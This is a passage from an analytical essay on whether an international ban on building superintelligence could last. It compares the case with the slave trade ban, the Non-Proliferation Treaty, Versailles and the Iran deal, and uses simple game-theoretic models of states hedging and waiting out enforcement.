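Moral opinion also changed. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), an international consensus against slavery as a "crime against humanity" grew from the mid-1840s, along with one of the first international treaty regimes, which spread from Europe to the Americas, the Arab world and Africa. This norm is hard to separate from British force, because the consensus formed while Britain was pressing hardest. The twentieth century is a better test of the norm. Nazi Germany deported millions of foreigners for forced labour,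 and the Soviet Union worked its prisoners on a huge scale, but neither made it legal again to buy and sell people. The norm held more firmly against the trade than against forced labour, the trade's original purpose. A norm against superintelligence might likewise deter governments from announcing a project to build it, while some of them built very general systems under another name.

Keohane's mechanisms explain little of this. Britain had no established regime to work through, and Kaufmann and Pape point out that it acted against the strongest international norm of the day, the freedom of the seas. The ban lasted mainly because states stopped wanting what it prohibited.

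### The Baruch Plan

Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because many governments still want them or rely on an ally that has them. The United States made the first proposal to ban them in June 1946, while it was the only country that had them. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous step in atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, and would promote its peaceful use. It would inspect every country, and no state could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the few it had.

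The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls agreed later. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States was still armed. Even after disarming, the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to build a bomb. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have given up its weapons with no way to check that nobody else was building any. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

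The American nuclear monopoly seems to have made agreement harder, because it gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently behind. The United States was also unwilling to fight a war to impose inspections. This counts against Amodei's hope of turning a temporary advantage into a lasting settlement, since Baruch had also offered a share of the benefits. But the United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946, and an enforcer with a large lead in AI might have more ways to apply pressure short of war.

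### A treaty between rivals

By the time states agreed on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), five of them had the bomb. Gibbons (2021) notes in *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that the 1964 test by China, the fifth, increased the fear that many more would follow. The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiations on the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

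Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to pursue disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for access to civil nuclear technology. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. All but five states now belong to it.

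More than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons, according to *Durable institution under fire*, but only four have them today besides the original five. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined and cheated, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six weapons in secret, dismantled them, and joined in 1991. Iraq and Libya violated the treaty but never finished a bomb.

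This is a better record than most people expected in the 1960s, and almost all of it came after the American monopoly ended. Political scientists have proposed several explanations, and each implies something different about what would happen if American power declined further.

### Superpower collusion

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty worked because the two superpowers acted together. In their theory, the superpowers coerce a few states, as a cartel would, but can do this only because most states comply voluntarily in exchange for benefits. Coercion in turn encourages voluntary compliance, because a government is more willing to go without the bomb if it expects the superpowers to stop its neighbours from getting one.

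Both superpowers had learned that a newly nuclear ally is hard to control, the United States from France and the Soviet Union from China. They shared the work of enforcement, and each made sure the other did not exploit its restraint by arming its own allies. In 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Both put pressure on South Africa, and it did not carry out the test.

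In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti wrote that Coe and Vaynman had paid too little attention to the wider Cold War. He gave more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to the approach of strategic parity, which forced both superpowers to accept the status quo and stabilise Europe. He added that Cold War strategy took priority when it clashed with non-proliferation. For example, the United States needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Harold Brown, then the US defence secretary, said of American objections to the Pakistani nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

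If Nuti's objection is right, the superpowers cooperated because neither could still hope to win, so America's loss of its lead helped bring about the treaty. Similarly, an AI ban enforced by the United States alone might become easier to share with China as China caught up, but only if both governments concluded that neither could win the race. AI parity may also be less stable than nuclear parity was. Each superpower could survive a first strike with enough weapons to destroy the other, so a small advantage was worth little, whereas a small advantage might decide a race to superintelligence.

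### Sanctions, guarantees and reactors

Nicholas Miller's explanation depends much more on American economic power. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, he set out to explain why nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have started one since. He attributes the decline to a policy, launched in 1976, that made American military and economic support conditional on a state's forgoing the bomb. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he finds that sanctions have not stopped programmes already under way, but that the threat of them has deterred states from starting.

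Sanctions that deter are easy to overlook because they are never imposed. Suppose ten governments are tempted to build a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters the eight that depend most on the United States. The other two go ahead because sanctions would hurt them least, and the sanctions imposed on them fail for the same reason. Anyone who counts only the states under sanctions will find two failures and no successes.

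The timing alone does not prove Miller right, because other things changed in the same years. India's 1974 test alarmed the main exporters of nuclear technology, which tightened their controls, and West Germany and Japan ratified the treaty in 1975 and 1976. But Miller also found that the states most dependent on the United States were the most likely to abstain from seeking nuclear weapons, which these general changes would not explain. If the threat of sanctions works the same way for AI, an enforcer should make it before a rival has a project to defend.

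American allies also had less need for a bomb because the United States promised to defend them. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) lists West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan among the friends that Washington coerced or persuaded out of their programmes. It is hard to say how much the promise itself mattered. Hal Brands, another reviewer in Maddux, wondered how much of the restraint in West Germany and South Korea came from the guarantee and how much from the American troops stationed there.

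Access to civil nuclear technology gave states another reason to join. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear energy were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons, even though the technology might seem to bring them closer to a bomb. Their energy programmes attract monitoring that can reveal a secret weapons project, and these states have more to lose from sanctions. A state that rents computing power from members of an AI ban might be in a similar position, because its supplier could see what it was doing and cut it off.

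### How much did norms matter?

A norm can lead governments to comply with a ban because their leaders come to see the banned thing as wrong, or as something a respectable country does not have. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a "norm cascade": a few committed states persuade others, and once enough have adopted the norm, the rest follow, largely for the sake of their standing. A norm also makes punishment easier to organise, because other governments already agree on what counts as a violation.

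The nuclear case contains evidence of all this, though most of it is ambiguous. Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including many with no American security guarantee and little fear of sanctions. But most of those states could not easily have built a bomb, so they gave up little by joining. States that do build weapons often hide them, as South Africa did and Israel still does, which means that open violation has consequences. Some of those consequences come from American pressure. After Washington failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building arsenals, it urged them to keep quiet about them.

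Argentina and Brazil are a useful test because both had advanced nuclear programmes and neither gave them up when American pressure was the main reason to do so. Around 1990 their new civilian governments ended the rivalry, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's sites. Both later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Reassurance between neighbours probably mattered more here than a belief that nuclear weapons were wrong, and it did not require a dominant power.

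The nuclear norm is also weaker than the one against the slave trade because it allows five countries to have the weapons it forbids to all others. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT after New York* describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain whose disarmament part has become the most fragile. Many states surely regret agreeing in 1995 to extend the treaty permanently, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Future of the Nuclear Order*, because they can no longer demand disarmament in exchange for renewal. In 2021 a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone took effect, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

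Norms probably mattered most for states that were only mildly tempted to build a nuclear bomb. Among the few with strong reasons to want one, pressure and security guarantees from great powers better explain why some stopped and others did not.

### The treaty in 2026

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail this way. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

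The five recognised nuclear powers quarrelled in public about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure on both their resistance and the Iran war. So some superpower collusion survives, with the five states protecting their own privileges.

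Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided over the conference, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, was a little more hopeful, finding that states still strongly supported the treaty in words but did not follow through. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, thinks that those who see a grave decline and those who point out that the treaty's obligations remain in force are both partly right. The conferences are a poor measure of compliance. No state has tested its first nuclear weapon since North Korea did in 2006, and all three failures came after that.

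Iran is a more serious test. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection obligations. Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, reports in *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* that 23 of the board's 35 members voted in favour, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China had voted for a similar step in 2006. The great powers may still share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but they no longer agree on how to deal with a treaty member suspected of breaking the rules.

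That month 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal, claiming that accepting inspections had brought Iran no security and had helped its enemies identify targets, according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. The claim is self-serving, but inspectors under an AI ban would face the same suspicion, because an attacker could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets. In November the chairman of the parliament's security committee said that parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly if Iran's leadership decided to leave. Russia does not want Iran to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

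### Did the treaty ever face a loss of American hegemony?

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949 and its clear nuclear superiority by about 1970, but it kept the world's largest economy, its alliances and a navy that could reach every ocean. When members extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had no equal. A sceptic could therefore say that the treaty has never had to survive the loss of its dominant power. *Durable institution under fire* argues that Keohane and others who doubted that regimes need a dominant power never examined the non-proliferation regime in detail, and that Washington and Moscow were essential to it.

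The sceptic is mostly right. The treaty's record is good evidence that a ban can survive the loss of its enforcer's lead in the banned technology, but poor evidence that it can survive the loss of the rest of its enforcer's power. But American power has been declining relative to that of other countries, and Anderson and colleagues have looked for the effects. On an index of the resources needed to fight a conventional war, the American share of world power was above 20 per cent throughout the 1960s and had fallen to 13 per cent by 2016. China's share rose from 11 per cent in 1989 to 23 per cent in 2016. The index includes measures such as population and steel output, so it probably overstates China's power, but America's share of world output has also fallen since 1990, from 20 to 16 per cent.

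The decline is steepest in civil nuclear technology. Foreign suppliers have begun building 33 reactors since 2000, of which American companies supplied four and Chinese and Russian companies together supplied nineteen. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to give up uranium enrichment in a legally binding agreement, but it settled for a statement of intent because Japan and Russia were ready to sell Vietnam reactors on easier terms. American sanctions have also lost some of their force. By 2022 Iran was selling more oil to China than it had in 2017, before the United States reimposed sanctions.

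Allies now ask for more as well. In 2023 the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear matters and to deploy its forces more visibly, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. Anderson and colleagues see this as a sign that Washington must offer more to get the same result. They also use the political scientist Vipin Narang's term "sheltered pursuit" for building a bomb under the protection of a great power. More states could try this as America's rivals grow stronger.

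So far, the decline in American power has made non-proliferation harder to maintain and loosened its terms, but it has not produced a new nuclear state. That fits Keohane's argument, but the same would be true if the treaty still depended on American power and enough of it remained. A fairer test would have to wait until the United States could no longer protect South Korea or threaten other countries' trade.

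### How an AI ban would differ

An AI ban would share some features with each of these bans, but in several ways it would be harder to keep.

| | Atlantic slave trade | Nuclear weapons | AI ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How visible is a violation?** | Ships were visible, but foreign flags protected them | Reactors and tests are hard to hide; enrichment plants less so | Large data centres are hard to hide; small clusters are not |
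| **How long do others have to respond?** | Decades | Usually years | Unknown, perhaps months |
| **What does a violator gain?** | Cheap labour | Protection from attack | Possibly dominance, possibly disaster |
| **Does the enforcer abstain?** | Yes | No | It would have to |

No discovery since 1970 has much reduced the amount of nuclear material needed to violate the NPT by building a bomb. The IAEA puts that amount at roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Centrifuges made enrichment plants smaller and easier to hide, and Iran and others took advantage of that. But the change was slow, and inspectors could keep nuclear weapons in check for half a century while looking for much the same things. Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would probably have to look for smaller sites every year, because algorithms keep improving.

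Neither of the earlier bans had to work perfectly. Brazil went on importing slaves for more than forty years after Britain banned its own trade. Captives suffered terribly because of the delay, but Britain was still able to act against the Brazilian trade in 1850. Four states acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and the treaty survived because their neighbours could still rely on deterrence or on allies. If one superintelligence is enough to cause disaster, an AI ban with the NPT's record of four exceptions in half a century would have failed.

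The temptation to break an AI ban would probably be greater too. A poor state can deter an invasion with a few nuclear bombs, but they earn it no money and don't let it take over the world economy. Advanced AI might bring both money and military power. On the other hand, fear of the technology could keep some governments to a ban. Such fear did much less to sustain the earlier bans, since a slave trader was unlikely to be killed by the people he transported, and a state can keep a nuclear bomb locked away.

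An enforcer that obeyed its own AI ban should not expect this alone to earn it trust. Britain gave up its own slave trade at great sacrifice, yet France and the United States still suspected it of using its patrols to control the seas. Abstaining would at least avoid the complaint that has troubled every recent NPT conference, that some states keep weapons denied to others. But the American arsenal, which causes much of that complaint, also allowed Washington to promise South Korea and West Germany that they did not need bombs of their own. An abstaining enforcer would have no superintelligence to protect its allies with. It could promise only to find and stop a violator in time, and that promise would become less convincing as its lead shrank.

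## Would states that expect the lead to fade simply wait?

A government that wants superintelligence but fears the enforcer can comply with an AI ban while the enforcer is strong and plan to cheat or withdraw later. Waiting breaks no rule, and from outside it looks the same as loyal compliance.

### Counting back from the last year

Game theorists have a standard argument that cooperation cannot survive a known end date. Suppose two states each gain 3 a year while both keep a ban, and 1 a year if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Each complies because it expects cheating to bring retaliation from the other in later years.

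Now suppose both states know that the arrangement will end after year ten. In year ten neither state can be punished later, so both cheat. Since both will cheat in year ten whatever happens, good behaviour in year nine earns no reward, and both cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to year eight, and so on back to year one. Each state gains 10 over the ten years, when it could have gained 30 if neither had cheated.

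Nobody would know exactly when the enforcing state's lead will end, and this changes the result a good deal. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year's gains compared with this year's, so that δ = 0.9 means a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 now. If there is a chance h each year that the ban collapses for reasons outside the two states' control, next year's gains arrive only with probability 1 − h, so their weight falls to δ(1 − h).

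In the example, a state that cheats gains an extra 2 this year but loses 2 in each later year if the other state then cheats for ever. Cooperation is worthwhile as long as the weight on next year is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.9, the states would keep the ban even if it had a 44 per cent chance of collapsing each year.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the unravelling argument little practical importance because it fails when the game changes slightly, for example if the states do not share knowledge of the last date.

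That is reassuring for trade deals, where one year of cheating brings a modest gain. But if cheating once brought 20 instead of 5, states would comply only if the weight on next year was at least 0.89. With δ = 0.9, the yearly chance of collapse would have to be below 1 per cent. A state that succeeded in building superintelligence might also be beyond retaliation. It would then care less about how others might respond in later years than about whether they would catch it before it finished.

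### When detection gets a little worse each year

The earlier payoff example can show how such a state would choose when to break the ban. Complying was worth 20, and for a government that saw a 10 per cent chance of disaster, building in secret was worth 70 − 120d, where d is the chance of getting caught.

Suppose the chance of getting caught, d, is 0.9 when the ban begins and falls by 0.1 a year as the enforcer's lead shrinks. Building is worth −38 to the government at the start and 10 in year 4. By year 5, d is 0.4 and building is worth 22, slightly more than complying, even though the government's aims have not changed.

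If the project needs three years of permitted preparation, such as building power stations and training engineers on licensed systems, the government would start preparing in year 2. Breaking the ban that year would still not be worth the risk, because the chance of getting caught would be 70 per cent. Governments that are more worried would start preparing later or not at all.

| Chance of disaster, as the government sees it | Year in which building starts to pay | Year in which preparation starts |
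|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 7 | 4 |
| 25% | 9 | 6 |
| 30% | never | never |

At a 10 per cent chance of disaster, though, the value of building keeps rising by 12 a year after year 5, until it reaches 70 in year 9, when nobody can detect anything. A patient government with no competitors would therefore keep complying well after cheating had become worthwhile.

Competitors would make such a state hurry. In the earlier two-state example, a race between two governments that both saw a 10 per cent danger was worth −20 to each. Suppose two such governments expect to start racing in year 5, and the enforcer cannot stop both projects at once. Each would do better to start alone in year 4, when building is worth 10. But each knows that the other can work this out, so each would expect a race in year 4 and do better to start alone in year 3, for −2. By the same reasoning,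 starting alone in year 2, for −14, is better than a race in year 3. The reasoning stops at year 2, because building alone in year 1 is worth −26, which is worse than a race.

So fear of a rival can bring the break forward by three years, and without good detection at the start it would come even sooner. If both states needed until year 3 to prepare, neither could break the ban before then, though both would have reason to start preparing on the first day.

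Real governments would have to guess their chance of getting caught breaking the ban, and they might guess too high. An enforcer that kept its methods secret could benefit from this for some time after losing its lead.

### Cheating at once, or asking for better terms

Cheating at once is the worst choice in this example because detection is best at the beginning. Under a real ban, detection might start out poor and improve. Under the MIRI draft, a government that meant to hide chips would do it in the first 120 days, before inspectors had counted them. States would be most tempted to cheat immediately during those months, and waiting would become more attractive once inspections worked well.

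A state that expects to grow stronger can also bargain. In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in, and both lose something every day they have no deal. Once one gives in, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the agreed terms.

Fearon finds that when states care a lot about the future, a deal is easier to enforce but harder to reach. Political scientists had mostly thought that such states cooperate more easily. But the longer a deal will last, the more its exact terms are worth, and the more reason each side has to hold out. In one of his examples, winning the argument over terms makes a state 20 per cent better off than losing it. If leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time, even in the slowest version of the game. By his formula, the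 average delay is one year at that discount rate and five years at 2 per cent.

Governments would therefore probably bargain harder over an AI ban meant to last for decades than over one meant to last five years. A state that was catching up would have a further reason to hold out. In Fearon's model, the side that loses less from having no deal tends to get its way, and this state would have less to lose each year its own tools improved.

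Holding out is risky for a state that the others don't need. Fearon notes that in talks among many states, the others may make a deal without the holdout. Under the MIRI draft, a state left out would lose access to AI chips. A small country would probably join on the terms available and ask for better ones later, but China could hold out from the start, since no ban would work without it.

States that have already signed a deal can also reopen it when power shifts. Fearon's condition for compliance shows why a lopsided ban might need to be reopened. Suppose cooperation produces benefits worth 1 a year in total, and a state that cheats gains 2 a year until others notice and respond, after which cooperation ends for good. Suppose also that the state discounts the future by 10 per cent a year.

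| The state's share of the benefits | What it loses each year if cooperation ends | Longest delay in catching it at which it still complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 5.7 years |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.1 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.4 years |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a state with a poor share may comply while the ban's collapse would hurt it badly, then stop complying once it is strong enough that a collapse would do it little harm. An enforcer could partly offset this by giving the state a larger share, either by widening access to its computing clusters or by giving up exemptions for its own tools.

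Fearon also points out that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody can enforce. They may still sign something vague for political reasons. If a government with large AI ambitions accepted strict limits almost without argument, other members should wonder how long it expected to follow them.

### Hedging

Scholars of nuclear weapons call the preparation in the example "nuclear hedging". The Israeli scholar Ariel Levite described it in a 2002 article on why so few states had built the bomb. In *Living with nuclear hedging*, Bowen and Moran (2015) quote his definition, under which a hedging state keeps, or appears to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years, using its own technology. They shorten this to "latency with intent", where latency is the technical ability to build a weapon.

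Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, distinguish three conditions that people often confuse. A state with latency has useful technology but no plan for a weapon, and would probably need more than two years to make one. A hedging state has deliberately created the option to build a weapon, but would need more than six months to do so. A threshold state could have at least one bomb within about three to six months of deciding to build one.

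By that measure, several countries could already be at the threshold when an AI ban began, at least in hardware. By the earlier figures, 100,000 H100 chips could reach Aguirre's cap in about four months. Anyone who owned that many chips in a legal, inspected data centre could begin such a run on the day the inspectors left, though it might not produce superintelligence.

The Washington Institute calls the ways a hedging state can move to a nuclear weapon sneak-out, creep-out and overt breakout. In a sneak-out, the state makes fissile material at a secret site, as Iraq and Libya tried to do. In a creep-out, it slowly expands its declared production until it could finish a weapon quickly. In an overt breakout, it moves to a weapon openly. Under an AI ban, sneak-out would mean a hidden computing cluster, and creep-out might mean ever larger licensed training runs for specialist systems that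 gradually became more general.

Legal withdrawal would be a poor route to superintelligence under the agreement proposed by the MIRI Technical Governance Team. A departing state must spend its twelve months' notice helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and others may still act against it afterwards if it races for superintelligence. A government that had been waiting for the lead to fade would more likely cheat in secret or expel the inspectors without notice.

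Hedging would be harder to prove with AI than with nuclear technology. Bowen and Moran judge a state's intentions partly by comparing the size of its programme with its civilian needs. In April 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, which could enrich far more uranium than the country needed, particularly as Russia was to supply the fuel for its next reactors. Advanced chips have so many uses that an inspector would struggle to show that a government had too many. A company might also build up the same chips, power and engineers for profit, without intending to break the ban, and its government could take them over later.

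The option can be useful even if the state never takes it up. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) studies how Iran used its position after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. By then Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. In the first months of the war, fear that Iran would expand its programme helped persuade Washington not to censure it at the IAEA. But the programme also made Iran a target for the bombing of June 2025.

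### Germany after Versailles

Germany between the world wars is probably the best-known case of a state that outlasted the enforcement of limits on its arms. The Treaty of Versailles, signed in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men, abolished conscription, and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Allied inspectors began work in 1920, and Allied troops occupied the Rhineland, in western Germany.

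Germany prepared to rearm, partly within these limits and partly by violating them. Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, trained his small force as the core of a much larger one, with men at each level learning the job of the level above. A German-backed design office in the Netherlands maintained German skill in building submarines by working for foreign navies. In the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go, Germany trained pilots at Lipetsk from 1925, and later tested poison gas and trained tank crews at other sites.

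The Allies knew about some of this. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on the army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union, and a leading Social Democrat, Philipp Scheidemann, denounced them in the German parliament. The inspectors left anyway, on 31 January 1927. The treaty still allowed the Council of the League of Nations to order investigations by majority vote, but it never ordered any.

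Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. Britain, France and Italy protested. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet, including submarines, 35 per cent the size of Britain's.

The Allies lost the will to enforce the limits before they lost the ability. France and Belgium showed they could still use force when they occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, in 1923 to collect reparations, but the occupation was expensive and Britain disapproved of it. The United States had never ratified the treaty, so a promised American and British guarantee to defend France had lapsed. Many people in Britain had also come to think the terms were unfair, partly because the treaty presented German disarmament as a first step towards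 general disarmament, which never came. France still had the stronger army in 1935. A few years later, stopping Germany would have meant a major war, largely because nobody had acted sooner.

Germany's policy changed with its governments. In the 1920s they mostly tried to revise the treaty by negotiation while the army prepared to go further. The negotiations led the other powers to accept in principle, in December 1932, that Germany should have equal rights in armaments. Hitler came to power a month later and wanted far more than equality. He inherited officers, designs and trained crews that earlier governments had kept in readiness, so he could rearm faster than if those governments had fully obeyed the treaty.

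A government waiting out an AI ban would watch the enforcing state's domestic politics as closely as its technology. If voters there tired of paying for inspections, or came to think the ban unfair to other countries, cheating might be safe even while the enforcer was still years ahead.

### The Iran deal's expiry dates

Versailles put no end date on its arms limits. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China had a series of end dates, so it should be a good test of whether they encourage states to wait.

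Iran agreed to cut its operating centrifuges to 5,060 for ten years and to store more than 13,000 others under inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*. For fifteen years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power reactors, whereas weapons need about 90 per cent. Some inspection measures would run for twenty or twenty-five years. Iran also promised, with no end date, not to seek a nuclear weapon. In return, the other countries in the deal lifted sanctions.

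Until 18 October 2025, any of the other parties to the deal could restore the earlier UN sanctions if Iran broke it, and no member of the Security Council could veto this "snapback". That power would expire on that date, along with the UN resolution behind the deal.

Critics said the deal's expiry dates invited Iran to wait. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that Iran could keep to the deal and still end up with a huge enrichment programme once the limits lapsed. Barack Obama conceded part of the point the next month, saying that by about the thirteenth year Iran might need almost no time to make enough material for a bomb. Bowen and Moran warned that year that any deal would leave Iran with some latent ability to build a bomb, and that other governments might conclude that hedging had worked.

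The deal's defenders replied that Iran was then only two or three months from having enough material for a bomb, and that the deal would keep it about a year away for a decade. Inspectors would meanwhile learn a lot about the programme. FDD (2025), an American think tank that campaigned for snapback, quotes Joe Biden and John Kerry, who defended the deal in 2015, promising that sanctions would return if Iran cheated. That promise did not cover a state that obeyed every limit until the deal expired.

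Nobody found out who was right, because President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, even though inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, and USIP's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* notes that this made many of the expiry dates obsolete. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and The Times of Israel's *As 2015 deal fizzles out, Iran says it's no longer bound by* reports that no other country without a nuclear weapons programme has done so.

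The European Union was due to lift some of its own sanctions on Iran in October 2023. It kept them because Iran was no longer complying with the nuclear deal, according to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*.

Britain, France and Germany could restore UN sanctions on Iran only until October 2025, and they started the snapback process that August. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), China and Russia proposed extending the deadline to April 2026, but the Security Council did not adopt the proposal. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the deadline.

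The two sides now disagree about whether the UN restrictions on Iran still apply. The restored resolutions prohibit Iran from enriching any uranium (Arms Control Today, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the UN that every restriction ended on 18 October (The Media Line, *Iran Tells UN Its Nuclear Restrictions Under Resolution 2231 Have Expired*). China and Russia joined Iran in arguing that the three European governments had no right to use snapback because they had stopped meeting their own commitments under the deal.

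A true test would have required Iran to receive the promised benefits until the limits expired, and then choose what to do. Its record is ambiguous. It kept complying for fourteen months after the United States left the deal, perhaps because it valued the deal or because it hoped Europe would make up for the lost trade. Its earlier conduct looks more like stalling. Bowen and Moran describe how, from 2002 to 2012, Iran entered talks, left them and made new proposals while its programme advanced.

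The case does show that an end date puts pressure on the enforcers too. The Europeans had to restore sanctions in September or lose the power to do so in October. An AI ban whose penalties expired on a known date could push its enforcers into a confrontation just before then, even if the other side was willing to keep talking.

### Why a state might not wait

Waiting is less attractive if rivals are waiting too. The government in the example expected to gain 22 by building alone in year 5, but if another state starts at the same time, both end up in a race worth −20 to each. Complying while the other builds would be even worse, at −110, so fear of the race would not stop either state from preparing. It would, however, give both a reason to agree on new inspections before year 5, which would leave each with 20.

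The cost of preparation is another possible obstacle, but it seems a weak one. If preparation cost the government in the example 10 in total, building would become worthwhile in year 6 instead of year 5. In practice, much of the preparation would pay for itself, because power stations and legal data centres earn money even if no one misuses them.

A better reason to doubt that states would wait is that few governments hold the same aim for long. Suppose a government that plans to break the ban has a 10 per cent chance each year of abandoning the plan because of an election, a coup or a change of mind. After five years, 59 per cent of such governments would still plan to break it, and after ten years, 35 per cent would.

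Most of the states that explored a nuclear option also stopped short of building weapons or reversed course, but they did so under pressure from Washington. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* mainly credits the political climate the United States created, and warns that some of these states may yet abandon restraint. Their record is therefore weaker evidence about what hedging states do once the enforcer has declined.

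Governments also change for the worse, as Germany's did in 1933. A cautious government may hedge by keeping the option to build superintelligence, with no intention of using it, and leave a reckless successor only months away from building it. Assurances about the present government's intentions would not protect against this, but limits on how many chips and how much power a state can gather would.

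### A ban that only has to last long enough

Some proponents want the ban only as a pause, so its end need not be a failure, though the argument so far has treated it as one. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes halting the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely. It thinks alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, may take years to solve. If solving it took twelve years, a ban that collapsed in its fifteenth year would have served its purpose, and a government that had waited those fifteen years to break it would have done little harm.

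Buying time has worked before against nuclear proliferation. Levite considers it the key part of any strategy against proliferation, having found many states somewhere between pursuing the bomb and giving it up. A shorter ban might also be easier to negotiate, since Fearon's model predicts that states settle faster when less of the future is at stake.

It is very uncertain whether a ban would last long enough for researchers to solve the alignment problem. If each year of research had a 5 per cent chance of solving it, the chance of a solution before the ban ended would be 23 per cent for a five-year ban, 40 per cent for a ten-year ban and 64 per cent for a twenty-year ban. If enforcement came to depend mainly on the American lead in chips, which will probably last into the 2030s, something like the ten-year figure seems more realistic than the twenty-year one. Research might also go more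 slowly under a ban, because nobody could test safety methods on systems more capable than those that already existed.

A pause should probably end when certain conditions are met rather than on a fixed date, so that no government can plan around a known final year. But someone would have to judge whether the conditions had been met, and a government eager to build would be inclined to say yes. The MIRI draft's consensus rule would let either the United States or China block an end to the pause. This would make a premature end less likely, but it might also prolong the pause after one of them had lost patience with it.

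Progress on safety could weaken the ban. If promising research persuaded a frightened government that the danger had fallen, it might comply only if it expected to get caught cheating. That would do little harm if the research had made superintelligence safe. But if the government was too optimistic, it would start building while the danger was still high, and by then the enforcer might no longer be able to find the project.

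## What would the enforcer do as its lead shrank?

The enforcer of an AI ban can see its lead shrinking, and it can act before it becomes too weak to do so. It could attack the projects of states that are catching up, or break the ban itself to regain its lead. It could also give up some of its advantage in exchange for rules that would protect it once it was weaker. A government that plans to wait out the ban is therefore counting on the enforcer to let it.

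### Why a promise may not be enough

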